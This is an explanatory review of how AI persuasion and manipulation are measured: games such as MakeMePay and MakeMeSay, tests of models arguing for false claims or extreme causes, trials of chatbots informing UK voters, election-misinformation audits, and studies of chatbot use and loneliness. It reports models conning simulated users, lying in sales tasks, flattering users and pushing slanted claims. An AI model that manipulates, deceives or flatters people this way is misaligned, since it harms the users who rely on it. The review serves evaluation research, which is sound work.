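OpenAI devised a game called MakeMePay to measure manipulation. The model under test is instructed to play a con artist, and a second model plays the persuadee, who has an imaginary $100. They exchange messages until the persuadee pays or withdraws, for at most ten turns. The persuadee pays by writing a tag that names an amount, which a simple program detects. If the persuadee mentions a sum but doesn't write a tag, another model reads the conversation and works out how much the persuadee gave. In Dementaviciute and colleagues' version, a model's score is the average amount it obtained over 250 games.

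In MakeMeSay, another OpenAI game, only the tested model knows a secret codeword, and it has to get the persuadee to say it. If the codeword were "bridge", the model might start a chat about a holiday in San Francisco. After 15 rounds the persuadee tries to guess the codeword, and a third model judges the guess. The tested model wins if the persuadee said the word first and then failed to identify it.

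Results from games like these once counted towards decisions about whether to release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* rated the model's persuasion risk "medium", the highest rating the company's rules then allowed for a release.

Both games measure what the persuadee does, while other tests measure what it believes. In Subjective Opinion, the persuadee rates its support for a social or political claim from 1 to 5 before and after a seven-message exchange. The score is the change divided by the largest possible change in that direction, so a move from 2 to 4 scores (4 − 2) / (5 − 2) = 0.67. Rewrite Text has no persuadee. The model rewrites a human-written passage to make it more persuasive, and a program trained on people's comparisons of such passages scores the new version against the original.

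### Nine tests under the same conditions

Dementaviciute and colleagues chose tests with public code they could adapt to a common set-up. Where a test needed a persuadee or a judge, GPT-4.1 mini played the persuadee and GPT-4o the judge. Every model was tested on the same claims, codewords and questions. In three of the original studies, each model had played its own persuadee, so an easily persuaded model could have looked persuasive.

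| Test | Type | The model's task | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Rational | Win support for a claim | Persuadee's rating before and after |
| Reduce Meat | Rational | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Change in persuadee's stated intention |
| Rationale | Rational | Justify using one argument rather than another in a speech | Judge's comparison with a text by GPT-4 |
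| Rewrite Text | Rational | Make a passage more persuasive | Program trained on human judgements |
| Benign Request | Rational | Talk a reluctant persuadee into a harmless request | Judge's rating of the attempt |
| False Claim | Manipulative | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | Whether the persuadee then gives that answer |
| MakeMePay | Manipulative | Con the persuadee out of money | Dollars obtained |
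| MakeMeSay | Manipulative | Get the persuadee to say a codeword unawares | Share of games won |
| Mislead Debate | Manipulative | Defend a wrong answer in a three-way debate | Shift in the other two debaters' answers |

The fifteen models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, which can run on a laptop, to five that the study classes as frontier models: Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5.

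Dollars and win rates are not comparable, so the researchers compared the order in which each test placed the models. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then, when there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

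Suppose one test ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, D, A, E, C. Model A drops two places, B rises one, C drops two, D rises two and E rises one. The squared differences sum to 4 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 14, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 14)/120 = 0.3. A different model comes first on each test, and model C comes third on one and last on the other.

Nobody has a definitive measure of persuasiveness to check the tests against. Agreement between the tests would not prove that they measure persuasion, because they could all have the same flaw. But if each test gives stable results and the tests still disagree, they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

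### Seven models in first place

The average correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.25, slightly lower than in the example, and the highest was only 0.73. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

Random noise does not explain this. The researchers repeatedly split each test's items into two random halves and compared how the halves ranked the models. The rankings were similar for eight of the nine tests, with reliabilities of 0.82 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The average of 0.25 excludes the ninth, Mislead Debate, because its reliability was only 0.74, apparently because a limit on message length cut off some arguments. Correcting for the remaining noise raised the average only to 0.29.

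The limited agreement between tests came mostly from the weaker models, since most tests ranked the smallest ones near the bottom. Among the five frontier models, the average correlation was 0.00. That figure is rough, because with only five models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking can change a correlation by 0.1 or more, and a different five might have produced more agreement. Still, regulators and safety policies focus mainly on frontier models, and the choice of test may largely determine which of these looks most persuasive.

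### Open and disguised refusals

The researchers scored refusals and empty replies as zero, the same as an attempt that had no effect. Excluding them raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. Nearly all of the difference came from three of the 120 scores. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, refused almost every game of MakeMePay.

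Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five rational tests and among the bottom two on all three reliable manipulative tests. Its MakeMePay score alone understates its ability to persuade, because it refused to do the task.

Some refusals are harder to spot. In False Claim, each model wrote 1,320 paragraphs, arguing for each of 120 false answers in eleven styles. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64 per cent of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When it argued for the claim, the persuadee gave the false answer 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the median model. If its corrections never misled the persuadee, its overall score would be about 0.36 × 0.91, or 33 per cent. A model of median skill that declined only 12 per cent of the time, the lowest rate in the study, would look much more dangerous,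 with a score of 0.88 × 0.63, or 55 per cent.

The 91 per cent may overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's persuasiveness, because it covers only the paragraphs in which the model went along with the task, and those may have involved claims that were easier to believe. But across the fifteen models, those that declined most often also tended to persuade best when they tried. When the researchers counted only the paragraphs that supported the false claim, the test's average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

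Dementaviciute and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators report refusals, including disguised ones, separately from success. They also recommend using several tasks that match the risk in question, because the rankings differed even with refusals excluded.

### What persuasion scores share with exam results

The five rational tests correlated moderately with one another, averaging 0.56. The three reliable manipulative tests showed almost no correlation with one another (0.03) or with the rational tests (0.06). This difference may be due to chance, because the researchers tried 18 ways of grouping only eight tests. After they corrected for that, a gap this large could arise by chance 39 per cent of the time. The labels are also debatable. Benign Request counts as rational because its goal requires no deception, but its prompt lists fifteen manipulative strategies the model can use.

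General capability accounts for some of the agreement. The researchers tested every model once on knowledge and reasoning and once on following instructions, then averaged the two results into a capability score. The Subjective Opinion ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with this score, higher than with any other persuasion test, so evaluators could have roughly predicted the ranking from capability alone. The correlation with capability was −0.04 for MakeMePay and −0.57 for False Claim, where more capable models declined the task more often.

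Two tests can agree simply because more capable models do well on both. The model rankings from Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat had a correlation of 0.56, but adjusting both rankings for capability lowered it to −0.01. Across all the reliable tests, the adjustment lowered the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15.

Persuasion scores that rise with general capability don't necessarily indicate a flawed test, since arguing well takes knowledge and coherence. In the 2024 experiment on American readers, basic competence also accounted for most of the larger models' advantage. But when a developer reports that a new model is more persuasive than the last, the increase may only reflect that the new model is better at most things.

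### Testing whether a model tries

In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) separated models' willingness to persuade from their ability by ignoring whether the persuasion worked. They gave models 600 statements, from harmless opinions to calls for terrorism and torture, and told them to persuade a simulated user who disagreed. An evaluator model then recorded only whether each message tried to persuade. Three researchers who labelled a sample of messages agreed with the evaluator 84 per cent of the time.

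GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of the 100 most harmful topics, but refused every time when asked for direct help with the same 100 acts. Its safety training evidently stopped it from helping users commit crimes, but did not reliably stop it from persuading them to do so. Kowal and colleagues call what they measured propensity, but willingness is the more accurate term because the model was instructed to persuade.

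The same team tested newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10 per cent of the most harmful topics, which suggests that developers can largely fix the problem. However, Gemini 3 Pro complied about 90 per cent of the time when set to reason briefly before answering, compared with 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Gemini 3 Pro was set to reason for longer, the rate fell to about 25 per cent. Earlier Gemini versions had also varied widely, with no clear trend.

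*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) used a prompt that explicitly permitted manipulation and found that models' manipulation rankings barely correlated from one setting to another. In the sales setting, a scripted buyer asked five factual questions about a product, and the score was the share of the model's answers that were false or misleading. In the debate setting, the model argued for a false claim in front of three simulated jurors, and the score depended on how far their beliefs moved. The model that scored highest in the debates scored lowest in sales.

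Zaman and colleagues cannot easily show from these scores that models have no stable tendency to manipulate, because the debate score reflects success and the sales score reflects dishonesty. A model could debate well and sell honestly without being inconsistent.

Their results on what changes a model's behaviour are more useful to evaluators. In a bargaining game, a penalty for lying had the largest effect on how often models lied. In sales, the penalty had almost no effect and product quality mattered most, since an honest answer about a defective product would lose the sale. A test that varied only the penalty would therefore miss the most important factor in sales.

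### Winning the crowd and winning the argument

Scores on the same task can also diverge when only the scoring method changes. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collected 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine AI systems built from GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Mistral Medium. Each model debated alone, as a team of cooperating agents, and as a team with access to a database of arguments.

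The researchers ranked the debaters in two ways. More than 3,000 crowd workers compared short excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. Separately, a formal system classified every sentence as a move, such as making a claim, asking for a reason or conceding. A debater lost by accepting the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own.

The AI systems took the top nine places in the crowd's ranking. In the formal ranking, a student came first and students held five of the top ten places. The crowd's favourite, GPT-4o as a team with the database, came thirteenth. Robinson and colleagues interpret this as a gap between sounding persuasive and arguing soundly.

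The formal ranking is weak evidence about soundness, though. Each model judged for itself whether it had conceded, so it could avoid losing by continuing to defend a bad argument, or lose by admitting a good point. The crowd also saw only four turns of each debate. The study still shows that two reasonable ways of scoring the same debaters can produce very different rankings. In Dementaviciute and colleagues' comparison, the task seemed to matter more than the scoring method, but eight tests are too few to rule out that both matter.

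### How well simulated persuadees stand in for people

In seven of the nine tests, a language model plays the person being persuaded. The choice of model for this role does not seem to affect the rankings much. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini with a Claude model on two tests, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. But two language models may react alike and still both differ from people.

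Direct comparisons with people give mixed results. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), the same persuader talked to human participants and to simulated versions of them based on their self-descriptions. Its average effectiveness score was 7.85 with the humans and 7.50 with the simulations. But a judge model produced both scores by reading the conversations, so the result shows that the conversations looked similar, not that the humans changed their minds as much as the simulations did.

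*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) compared how simulated and real participants changed their attitudes to the environment. The simulated participants' attitudes moved in the same direction but too far. Those based on real people's profiles exaggerated the change in support for climate policies, and wholly invented ones exaggerated it more. If a simulation exaggerates every model's effect equally, it can still rank the models correctly, but evaluators cannot use it to estimate how many people a model would persuade.

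One reason for the difference may be that models are too reasonable. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had models play a court that heard evidence from historical London trials. By default, large models changed their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, which means that they weighed new evidence correctly against what they already believed. People often do not. Some, for instance, give too much weight to their starting point, which the researchers express as

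new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × Bayesian belief,

where χ runs from 0 for an ideal reasoner to 1 for someone who never budges. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty, and the evidence should raise this to 60 per cent. With χ at 0.5, the juror reaches only 40 per cent. Large models could imitate this and other biases when the prompt spelled out the rule. An evaluator could therefore test a persuader on a varied population of simulated people, though someone would still have to find out how common each bias is among real ones.

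Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested MakeMePay on people, with GPT-4o as the persuader. In the group that had only watched a video about the history of AI, 32.4 per cent agreed to pay. The researchers contrast this with a 57 per cent success rate in OpenAI's simulated version and suggest that simulations overstate how easily people give in. The comparison is unreliable because the 57 per cent appears to belong to a different model. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman on GPT-4.5*, GPT-4.5 was the persuader in OpenAI's test and GPT-4o was the target. The human figure also comes from a few dozen people who knew that no real money would change hands.

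The same experiment produced more robust evidence that people's resistance to persuasion can change. Some participants first spent about 15 minutes playing a language model in training, which taught them how such models produce persuasive text. Across three scenarios, their odds of being persuaded were 42 per cent lower than those of the group that watched the video. A simulated persuadee that matched the public today could become too gullible as people learn more about AI.

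Models can partly predict how people will react. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) used 1,035 conversations between people and AI systems and asked models to estimate how far each person's belief had shifted. Their estimates correlated with the actual shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5, but were systematically too high or too low. Tools that detect manipulative tactics did worse, since the tactics they found did not correlate with how much people changed their minds. That fits Google's experiments on people, in which more manipulation did not bring more success.

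Simulation is most justified for topics too dangerous to test on people, such as recruitment by terrorist groups. In a test like Kowal and colleagues', the persuadee does not need to be very realistic, because the evaluator scores only what the persuader writes. When other models replaced the persuadee and the evaluator, GPT-4o's rate of harmful attempts ranged from 56 to 74 per cent, so the main finding held. The test takes about ten minutes on a commercial model, so a developer could repeat it for every version and setting before release.

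Results from tests that count successes call for more caution, because the persuadee's reactions determine the score. But if a new model takes far more money than its predecessor from the same simulated persuadee, with no change in refusals, the developer has a good reason to pay for an experiment on people.

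## UK voters who asked chatbots about politics

When a chatbot isn't instructed to persuade, the outcome that matters is what its users know and believe afterwards, not how far they move towards an assigned position. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at AISI, measured users' knowledge and beliefs with a survey of voters and randomised trials.

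### From chatbot users to voters

The team surveyed 2,499 adults in the four days after the UK general election of July 2024. Of these, 1,024 were chatbot users, and 32 per cent of the users had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs. To convert this into a share of all eligible voters, multiply it by the share of voters who use chatbots at all:

(1,024 / 2,499) × 0.32 ≈ 0.41 × 0.32 ≈ 0.13.

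About 13 per cent of eligible UK voters had asked chatbots about politics. This share will grow if more people start using chatbots, even if the typical user asks about politics no more often than before.

The abstract describes these people as having sought information relevant to their vote in the week before the election, but the questionnaire was broader. It covered the previous four weeks, and the answer people ticked was "UK current affairs or political issues", including the election. Someone who had asked about the war in Ukraine three weeks earlier could have counted. In the same survey, 9 per cent of people named chatbots as a place where they had learned about British politics, compared with 54 per cent for television and 29 per cent for internet search.

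Surveys from 2026 don't show a clear rise. *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the week before that year's Scottish Parliament election. About one in ten people had used a chatbot to research policies, learn about candidates or check claims, and 7 per cent had used one to help decide how to vote. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people, found that 8 per cent of US adults were using chatbots for information about the November midterms. Two in five of those users, or about 3 per cent of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026).

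Another American survey gave a figure five times as high. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a Washington Post investigation, cites a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. "AI" may have included the summaries that search engines now place above their results, and the question may not have been limited to the current election, so the higher figure doesn't by itself show that the habit has spread.

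Elections appear even rarer in usage logs. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026. Nearly 6 per cent concerned politics, public policy or social issues, about 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. The election figures are compatible with the surveys, because a person needs only one such conversation to answer yes. Much political use is practical. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information-seeking, writing and document work accounted for 89.5 per cent of users' political messages.

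### Chatbots against search engines

For the main trial, Luettgau and colleagues recruited 1,147 UK residents through Prolific. They randomly assigned 584 to use a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral) and 563 to use a search engine.

Participants first rated statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Each issue had eight true statements, which the researchers drew from reports by think tanks with differing politics, and eight false ones. For example, one true statement was that the UK's ten warmest years on record had all occurred since 2002, and one false statement was that most migrants to the UK struggle to speak English. Participants then researched two of the four issues, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Their ratings on the other two issues showed how much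 their answers would have changed without the research.

People who learn something should agree more with true statements and less with false ones. The main analysis, which also took account of the issues people had not researched, found almost no difference between chatbots and search. Research improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26 (95 per cent interval 0.19 to 0.32) on the analysis's own scale, and the chatbots' advantage over search was 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13). The changes in people's ratings on a seven-point scale were small, though they seem to favour chatbots. Agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points among chatbot users and 0.08 among search users, while agreement with false ones fell by 0.18 and 0.10.

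The pattern was similar for all three chatbots. Their users also finished sooner, after about 18 minutes compared with 20 for search.

Researching the four issues also moved people towards progressive views, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or ordinary search. Without the search group, the researchers might have attributed this shift to left-wing bias in the chatbots.

Some of the quiz items are questionable. The researchers treated as true the claim that renewables already provide half of the UK's energy, which is roughly right for electricity but not for energy as a whole. They treated as false the claim that some scientists have said lockdowns had little effect on death rates, although some have. A chatbot or website that gave the correct answer would have lowered a participant's score. These items affect both groups, so they probably don't favour either tool, but they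 make real learning harder to detect.

### Persuasive and flattering versions

A second trial, with 1,711 people, compared the ordinary GPT-4o with two altered versions. The researchers told one version to persuade the user of a randomly chosen side of the issue, using only accurate information and logical argument. They gave the other a summary of the user's beliefs and told it to be as sycophantic as possible, flattering users and telling them what they wanted to hear. Neither instruction had a detectable effect on how well people told true from false, with an estimated difference from the ordinary version of 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.12).

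Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the altered versions did not change people's views any more than the ordinary one did. Their result supports only a narrower claim about knowledge. The persuasive model argued for a progressive position with some people and a conservative one with others, and the analysis ignored which side it had argued. If it moved each group towards its assigned side, the two shifts would have largely cancelled out in the average. The trial therefore doesn't contradict the 2025 UK experiment, in which researchers measured movement towards the side GPT-4o had argued and found shifts of 9 to 12 points.

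The trial also provides little evidence about dishonest persuasion, because the persuasive version had instructions to be accurate. In the 2025 experiment, the most persuasive set-ups were also among the least accurate.

### Audits of chatbots' answers

*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the research, suggests that widespread concerns may be "somewhat exaggerated". However, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls AI's effect on belief in misinformation an open question and acknowledges that other studies "found otherwise".

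In the 2024 survey, 87 per cent of those who had asked chatbots about politics found the replies accurate, but this doesn't establish that the replies were accurate, because people who look something up are often poorly placed to notice a mistake. In an audit, researchers avoid this problem by putting a set of questions to several chatbots and checking the answers themselves.

For *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen (2024) collected 300 responses to 100 questions in the two weeks before the UK election. ChatGPT and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, generally answered, while Google's Gemini often declined. When asked who was standing in the Welsh constituency of Alyn and Deeside, ChatGPT and Perplexity listed the correct candidates and linked to reliable sources, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots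 responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*. Other audits from that period were more critical. AI Forensics, for example, found a "systemic problem" of errors and evasive answers about German state elections in 2023.

For the American midterms, Schaul and Duncan tested six newer chatbots that search the web. They asked them to write voter guides for addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

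In that audit, 48 per cent of the guides did not state which congressional district the address was in. Of the guides that did, 22 per cent named the wrong one, so about 11 per cent of all guides (0.52 × 0.22) gave a wrong district. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) presented the first figure, the most widely repeated from the audit, as an error rate of nearly 48 per cent, although it counts omissions. The 11 per cent is still a serious failing, since a voter given the wrong district gets the wrong list of candidates for the House of Representatives.

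Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the American broadcaster NPR, describes a test of seven AI services, including Google's AI search summaries. The consulting firm Dewey Square Group ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, such as by causing them to miss a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's findings.

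Web access gives a chatbot current information but also exposes it to bad sources. Schaul and Duncan found that many of the errors came from websites that appeared to have been written with AI. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) cites a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, which rates news sites, in which leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network in a third of responses. The network publishes millions of articles a year, apparently for machines rather than people to read. The AISI trials could not have exposed this weakness, because their chatbots did not search the web.

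Audits are also hard to compare. According to *Polistemics* (2026), no standard election audit exists, and earlier audits never separated a model's mistakes from faults in the material it retrieved. Developers need to know which caused an error, because retraining a model will not remove false websites from its search results.

### How faulty answers can leave people better informed

An audit can find many errors in answers that still improve people's knowledge on average. Suppose a voter gets 60 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. She then asks a chatbot all 100 and believes every answer. If 14 per cent of the answers are wrong, she now gets 86 right.

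Suppose a voter holds 60 true beliefs and 40 false ones, and asks about all 100 of them to a chatbot that is wrong 14 per cent of the time. If the chatbot's mistakes are unrelated to what she already knew, it corrects about 34 of her false beliefs (86 per cent of 40) and replaces about 8 true ones with falsehoods (14 per cent of 60). An auditor would report 14 errors, and a trial would report a gain of 26 correct answers. A search engine that misled her equally often would produce the same gain, so a trial comparing the two would find no difference.

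The kind of question also matters. AISI's trials covered long-debated national issues, which models' training data covers extensively. The midterm audits tested chatbots on districts, deadlines and local candidates, which vary by place and election. A chatbot may explain immigration policy well but still give the wrong date for registering to vote.

When a trial averages belief ratings, an error can offset a correction. But a voter who misses the registration deadline can't vote, however much she has learned about climate change. For practical questions about voting, the share of misleading answers, which audits measure, is therefore a better guide to harm than the average gain in knowledge. However, unless auditors also check what people find without a chatbot, they can't show that voters would have been better off using something else.

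### When the chatbot is slanted

A chatbot can also mislead by selecting accurate facts that mostly favour one side. Velez and colleagues tested this during the four weeks participants spent getting used to the chatbot, before the eight-week experiment on basic income. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they instructed to present social media more positively to some people and to give others a balanced account of its benefits and drawbacks.

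The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations in favour of social media. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 25, that would be about 4 points. Three weeks later, the effect was 0.101 standard deviations, or 60 per cent of the original.

This is much larger than the 0.034 that the same researchers found for eight weeks of quiet arguments about basic income. The main difference is probably that everyone in the social media test was discussing the subject on which the chatbot was slanted. A slanted chatbot may therefore have little effect on the public as a whole, because few conversations concern any one political issue, such as immigration, but a noticeable effect on voters who ask about that issue.

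Users may barely notice a chatbot's slant. In the eight-week experiment, people with the slanted chatbot rated it 0.12 standard deviations more biased than people with the ordinary chatbot rated theirs, and were slightly less willing to recommend it. But the two groups trusted their chatbots about equally and used them about as often. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect a slant by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions, since any bias has to appear in its answers.

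Chatbots in public use can be slanted. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated topics such as baseball. Luettgau and colleagues did not test any model known for strong political bias, and they acknowledge that their results might underestimate the effect of such a model.

### What "no different from search" establishes

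In AISI's main trial, people's knowledge improved more on the issues they researched with a chatbot than on the issues they didn't research. This is good evidence that the research made them better informed. The evidence that chatbots are as good as search is weaker.

The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. To show that the tools were equivalent, the whole interval for the difference would have to fit inside that range, but it ran from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues cite the fact that their interval encloses the negligible range as support for finding no difference. This reverses the test, because a very imprecise study would also produce such an interval. The average gain was 0.26, so the data are consistent with search having been better by about a third of that gain, or chatbots by half of it.

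The researchers did not calculate beforehand how many people they would need. Because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, narrowing it from 0.11 to 0.05 would take (0.11 / 0.05)² ≈ 4.8 times as many people, or about 5,500. Even that would be enough only if the measured difference were exactly zero.

The participants were also unusual. About 57 per cent had been to university, and fewer than 3 per cent were over 65, an age group that made up nearly a quarter of the weighted survey sample. People practised at searching and judging sources may do well with either tool. The trial can't show whether someone who struggles with those skills would be safer with a list of websites or a single fluent answer.

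The finding that chatbots matched search is reassuring only to the extent that search is reliable, and search has changed since the trial. The comparison group used search without AI, but *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of American adults now see such summaries at least sometimes. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) found that Google users who see a summary are less likely to click through to other websites. If the summary and the chatbot make the same mistake, a trial comparing them will find no difference, even though both groups have learned something false. A new trial would therefore need a third group that reads only checked material, such as an electoral commission's website, to show how much voters could have learned from accurate sources.

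## The OpenAI and MIT studies of ChatGPT users

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two of the first large studies of emotional dependence on a chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a month-long randomised trial. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed logs of real conversations. OpenAI has since replaced the models that both teams studied, so the results are a poor guide to ChatGPT today. Researchers still face two difficulties that the teams ran into: people choose how much to use a chatbot, and researchers disagree about how to measure dependence on one.

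### What the trial randomised

The trial's 981 participants used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three interfaces (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). This made nine groups, averaging 109 people each. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which roughly means compulsive or unhealthy use.

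This design can show whether voice affects people differently from text, or personal conversations differently from impersonal ones, but not whether ChatGPT is better or worse for people than no chatbot, because every group used ChatGPT.

The March paper gave conflicting results on the effects of the assigned conditions. A mixed model, which accounts for repeated answers from the same person, showed no significant effect of interface or conversation type. Separate regressions showed some significant effects, and Fang and colleagues reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, though less so among heavy users. In a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), they reported no significant effects from any condition.

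The revised conclusion is safer. Phang and colleagues, who also summarise the trial, describe voice as better for well-being when they control for how long people used the chatbot. But participants chose how long to use it after being assigned an interface, so this control can bias the comparison. If voice is more inviting, for example, ten minutes a day might be ordinary for a voice user but unusual for a text user. The text users who reach ten minutes may then be especially lonely, which would make voice look better even if it had no effect.

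Nor does the lack of a significant effect show that the interfaces were equally good for people. With two groups of *n* people, the smallest difference that an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(1/*n* + 1/*n*) standard deviations.

With about 327 users per interface, the trial could reliably detect differences between interfaces of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. Adjusting for people's starting scores would lower that threshold, but the trial could still have missed a small effect. Only 39 per cent of the 2,539 people who enrolled finished, so the results may be missing people who disliked the chatbot or whose lives became too difficult for daily tasks.

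### Two readings of heavy use

Participants who talked to the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it, more prone to problematic use and less sociable than those who talked less. The pattern held whichever interface and conversation type the researchers had assigned. Longer use may have caused these outcomes, or people who were already lonely, or becoming so, may have chosen to talk to the chatbot for longer.

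A chatbot that has no effect on its users can look harmful if people who become lonelier for other reasons use it more. In a hypothetical month-long study of 100 people, 20 lose a job or a partner and their loneliness rises by 1 point, while the other 80 stay the same. Fifteen of the 20 become heavy users of the chatbot, as do 10 of the other 80. Loneliness then rises by an average of 0.6 points among the 25 heavy users (15/25) and 0.07 points among the 75 light users (5/75). Adjusting for how lonely everyone was at the start would not remove the error, because the losses came later.

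Low average use makes this kind of bias more likely. The researchers asked for at least five minutes a day, and participants averaged 5.32, or about two and a half hours over the month. Someone who talked for half an hour a day was therefore unusual in this sample, and may well have been unusual in other ways. Some of the correlation with problematic use is also close to circular, since people who use the chatbot a lot should score higher on a questionnaire about excessive use.

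Fang and colleagues found that participants who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more socially attracted to it, also scored higher on dependence and problematic use. These attitudes might help identify people at risk. But growing attached to a chatbot could also make a person trust it more, so the cause could run in either direction.

Following people for longer can show which change tends to come first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, psychologists tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, greater social use of chatbots predicted greater loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Both readings of the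 MIT result may therefore be partly right. The psychologists urge caution because their analysis was exploratory, and another event, such as a divorce, could cause both changes.

### Experiments that assign the conversations

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) randomly divided French adults into two groups to test whether talking to AI causes loneliness. They asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day, for 28 days, with any AI tool they liked. The other group carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressed feelings and ate more dinners alone.

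*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the experiment had 12,365 participants and that people in the AI group rated their conversations as more pleasant than the control group did. The AI group also spent less time with friends and family. As in the manipulation experiments, measuring user satisfaction would not have revealed the harm.

Because the assignment was random, this is the best available evidence that personal conversations with AI can cause loneliness. The average harm may be slight, however, because in so large an experiment even a very small effect can be statistically significant. In their preregistered plan, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) expected about 8,000 people to finish and calculated that they could detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. One of their measures adds up three questions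 about loneliness into a score from 3 to 9. If those scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the detectable effect is 0.12 points, as if one person in eight had moved one step on one question.

It is also unclear how much of the harm came from AI. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination and make people less inclined to go out. Writing about one's troubles every evening might do the same, and the control group had no comparable task.

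A smaller trial included groups that didn't use a chatbot. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how researchers randomly assigned 296 new students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, though with roughly 100 students in each group, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

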